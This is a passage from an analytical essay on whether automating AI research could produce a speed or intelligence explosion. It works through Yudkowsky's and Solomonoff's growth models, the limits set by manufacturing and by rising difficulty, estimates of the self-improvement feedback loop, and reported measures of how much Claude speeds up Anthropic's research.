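The aliens make a fair case against assuming that human speed is special, but the last row of the table suggests the two changes are not equal. Going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp reduces the computing available for each year of work by a factor of 260, while going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp reduces it by a factor of 2,500. AutomatedCorp's researchers would have an average of one chip each and would spend most of their time deciding which experiments to run.

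A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that companies have used much of their extra computing to train larger models, so the number of experiments they can run at close to full size has not grown with it. If those are the experiments that matter, past growth in computing is little evidence of what happens when they are scarce. Greenblatt replies that AutomatedCorp could develop smaller models. These would use about 1,000 times less training computation, a loss he equates to a little over four years of improvements in algorithms, but the company could then run many experiments at nearly full size.

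The commenter agrees that this might work, but doubts that researchers can learn everything from small models. He asks whether anyone could have developed today's reasoning models through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which could barely write a coherent paragraph. This is a serious problem for the very smallest models, but less so for AutomatedCorp, whose reduced models would still be far larger than GPT-2.

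Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore one further limit, the time a single long calculation takes. Forethought, a research organisation, treats this as one of the two main obstacles to very rapid progress in AI software, along with the fixed supply of computing. Training a new model can take months. For researchers working 50 times faster than people, a three-month training run would last 12 and a half years, and they couldn't build on the result until it finished.

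## The argument that speed would grow without limit

The fast researchers in the last section work at a fixed speed. But if some of them designed computers, and ran on the computers they designed, they could raise their speed. Running on a faster machine, they would finish designing the next one sooner. The speed explosion is the hypothesis that this cycle would make speed grow ever more quickly.

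### Doublings that add up to four years

In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced a web essay called *Staring Into the Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes its short version of the argument. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Since designers did the work behind each doubling, Yudkowsky restated the trend as one doubling per two subjective years of work. Once AIs as capable as people take over the designing, the first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

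2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After ten doublings, k is 1,024 and about a day and a half of the four years is left. After 20 doublings, k is just over a million and two minutes are left. Every doubling would still take the designers two subjective years, so they would not feel rushed.

The argument needs five premises:

1. Computing speed improves with the amount of thinking designers do, not with the passing of calendar time.
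2. AIs do all the designing, and their own speed doubles whenever computing speed does.
3. Nothing in the cycle takes time except thinking, or everything else speeds up by the same factor.
4. Each doubling takes as much work as the one before.
5. The doublings never run out.

The designers' software would at least keep pace with them, since it would run on the same improving chips. In Cannell's scenario, the mind became a million times faster while its computers stayed at the same speed.

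### Solomonoff's growing community

Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, but Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, describes a different loop. His machines become cheaper and more numerous, and none of them has to think faster than a person. He uses two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on new machines, and Solomonoff sets A at 0.173 so that x doubles every four years if the community stays the same size. If the community doubles, x doubles every two years, so the same money buys still more artificial scientists.

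At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculates that c would become infinite after 4.62 years at that rate, after 11.11 years at R = 0.1, and after 21.51 years at R = 0.01. (Solving his equations exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.) Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the time to reach infinity less than five times as long.

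Solomonoff thought 100-fold growth within the 11 years was very likely, but he did not expect the community to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where equations stop being valid, and that this one depended on computing costs continuing to fall exponentially.

### A year in the factory

Designing a chip does not produce one. Suppose that every generation also needs a fixed physical time t for manufacture and testing. The time to the next doubling is then:

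interval = 2 / k + t

With t = 1 year, the intervals are 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years, and they continue to shrink towards one year. Speed therefore approaches one doubling a year, which is exponential growth with no limit point.

| Doublings completed | Speed-up factor k | Years elapsed, thinking only | Years elapsed, with a year of manufacture each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
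| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 7.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 14 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.999996 | 24 |

By the end of the table, design work adds almost nothing to the delay. At k = 1,000,000, the designers finish two subjective years of work in about a minute of real time, then wait a million subjective years for the factory.

Even without a limit point, speed could still grow quickly if manufacture were short. If it took one day, 20 doublings would take four years and 20 days. Hutter also expects the fast minds to plan better factories as well as better computers, so the manufacturing time t might fall. If t started at one year and fell by 10 per cent with each generation, the manufacturing times would add up to ten years, and the limit point would return after 14 years. Such a steady fall seems unlikely to continue for long, because making chips involves chemical processes that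 don't speed up with the designers.

### When each doubling is harder

The work needed for a doubling may also rise. If each one takes r times as much work as the last, and thinking is the only delay, the total time is:

total = 4 / (2 − r) years, if r is less than 2

| Work compared with the previous doubling | Intervals in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5 | Limit point after 4 years |
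| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | Limit point after 8 years |
| Twice | 2, 2, 2 | One doubling every two years |
| Three times | 2, 3, 4.5 | Ever slower, with ten doublings taking 227 years |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort, which suggests that r is above 1. But r would have to be 2 to cancel the designers' growing speed completely, and the work per doubling would then rise a million-fold over 20 doublings. Rising difficulty is therefore a weaker objection to the speed explosion than manufacturing time, unless difficulty rises very steeply.

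The gains might shrink instead. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers that a series of exponentially shrinking improvements approaches a limit. If each generation of computers were faster than the one before by 100 per cent, then 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, they would never exceed 4.8 times the starting speed. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his argument, which concerned intelligence, assumes that every gain exceeds some minimum size. That answers the logical point, but it doesn't show that real gains would stay above a minimum.

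Physics would end the series in any case. Signal delay limits k to roughly ten million for a brain-sized machine, or only about 23 doublings. The practical question is whether these would take four years, as in Yudkowsky's version, or 27, if each doubling also required a year of manufacturing. Chalmers accepts that the process must stop somewhere, but thinks it could first push both speed and intelligence far beyond the human level.

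### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

An intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, is different from a speed explosion. A machine better than any person at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could then do the same. Chalmers does not count extra speed alone as an increase in intelligence, so either explosion could happen without the other.

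Speed could grow without any growth in intelligence. In Hutter's example of a world that contains only the game of noughts and crosses, a player who already knows the best strategy gains nothing by thinking a million times faster. Intelligence could also grow without any gain in speed. If each generation took two years to design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent but no faster, the tenth successor would arrive after 20 years and be 2.6 times as intelligent as the original, but the interval between generations would remain two years.

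Chalmers combines the two by supposing that every two subjective years produce a machine twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years. Two minutes before the four years were up, the machines would be a million times faster than at the start but only 6.7 times as intelligent. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

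In his reply, Chalmers argues that speed and numbers alone might almost be enough. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

To reach that speed, hundreds of minds working side by side would each need a k of about 158 million, some 16 times the limit for hardware as wide as a brain. The Manhattan Project also built huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, so the comparison applies only to its mental work.

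Hutter doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish the two kinds of improvement, because many programs give better answers with more computing power. Chalmers suggests separating faster hardware from better algorithms and letting people decide which to call intelligence. Hutter's insiders could not detect a uniform speed-up, but Chalmers thinks they would probably find some process that had not sped up with them.

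### Processors stopped getting much faster

The premise that computing speed keeps doubling no longer holds for processor clock rates. In 2004 Intel sold a 3.8 GHz desktop processor. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 GHz in short bursts. If clock rates had doubled every two years, they would have reached about 3,900 GHz by then. The main obstacle was heat, because shrinking transistors no longer saved enough power to offset the extra power needed for faster switching.

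Yudkowsky's essay used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. He later marked it obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the estimate or the argument from hardware trends. Chalmers thought the main obstacle to human-level AI was software.

Computing power has kept growing, but largely through parallel hardware. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Extra chips mostly make it possible to run more minds rather than faster ones, so this growth fits Solomonoff's loop much better than Yudkowsky's. The fast language-model services show that serial speed can still rise without a faster clock, but they don't show that it can double 20 times.

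### Software needs experiments

Better software can run on existing chips, so it doesn't have to wait for a factory. Yudkowsky relied on this in his 2013 paper, in which an AI improves its own programs or acquires more computers before it needs a new kind of chip. He compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. At that rate the reaction doubled every two minutes, but it would have died out if the average had been below 1.

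AI software has improved quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on one standard measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. This makes models cheaper to train but does not necessarily make them think faster. Most recent research on feedback concerns how capable AI systems become, so it is only indirect evidence about k.

Long training runs would still limit the pace. If every generation of software needed a three-month run, t would be a quarter of a year. Efficiency could then double at most four times a year, a 16-fold gain, however fast the researchers thought.

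A shortage of chips for experiments could matter more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and only 10 per cent on final training runs. They also describe two 2025 studies of whether computing would hold back automated research:

- Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Their results were inconclusive.
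- Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms for the main stage of training raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Progress in software may therefore depend partly on training ever larger models.

A laboratory could get better evidence by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of staff and computing, though Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive.

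### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop in which more capable AI finds better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms

If the result is below 1, progress slows down unless people keep adding staff, chips or data. At exactly 1, progress is exponential, and above 1 it accelerates by itself.

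They put the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to the index, so the loop would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by about 15 per cent (1 / 6.5). One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

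Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, so the loop's strength is about 0.6. At 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

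The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on very uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably much too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But they cite another estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and research effort unchanged, their formula gives a lower threshold of about 7 per cent, which the loop would already pass. In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calculation a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

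A loop that passed the threshold could also stall later. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double that usage. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

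*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. The index measures who does the work rather than how quickly it gets done. Even if the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads had taken 26 per cent of the time and Claude now did it instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35.

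Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The table compares this judgement with other measures, most of which Cunningham and colleagues collect.

| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
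|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic, from its own records | About 8 times as much in mid-2026 as in 2024 |
| Engineers' productivity | Anthropic's engineers, in a survey | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' productivity | The workers themselves, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pace of Anthropic's research | Anthropic's own judgement | Significantly faster, but less than twice as fast |

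The measured gains are largest for writing code and smallest for research as a whole, perhaps partly because people still have to review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.
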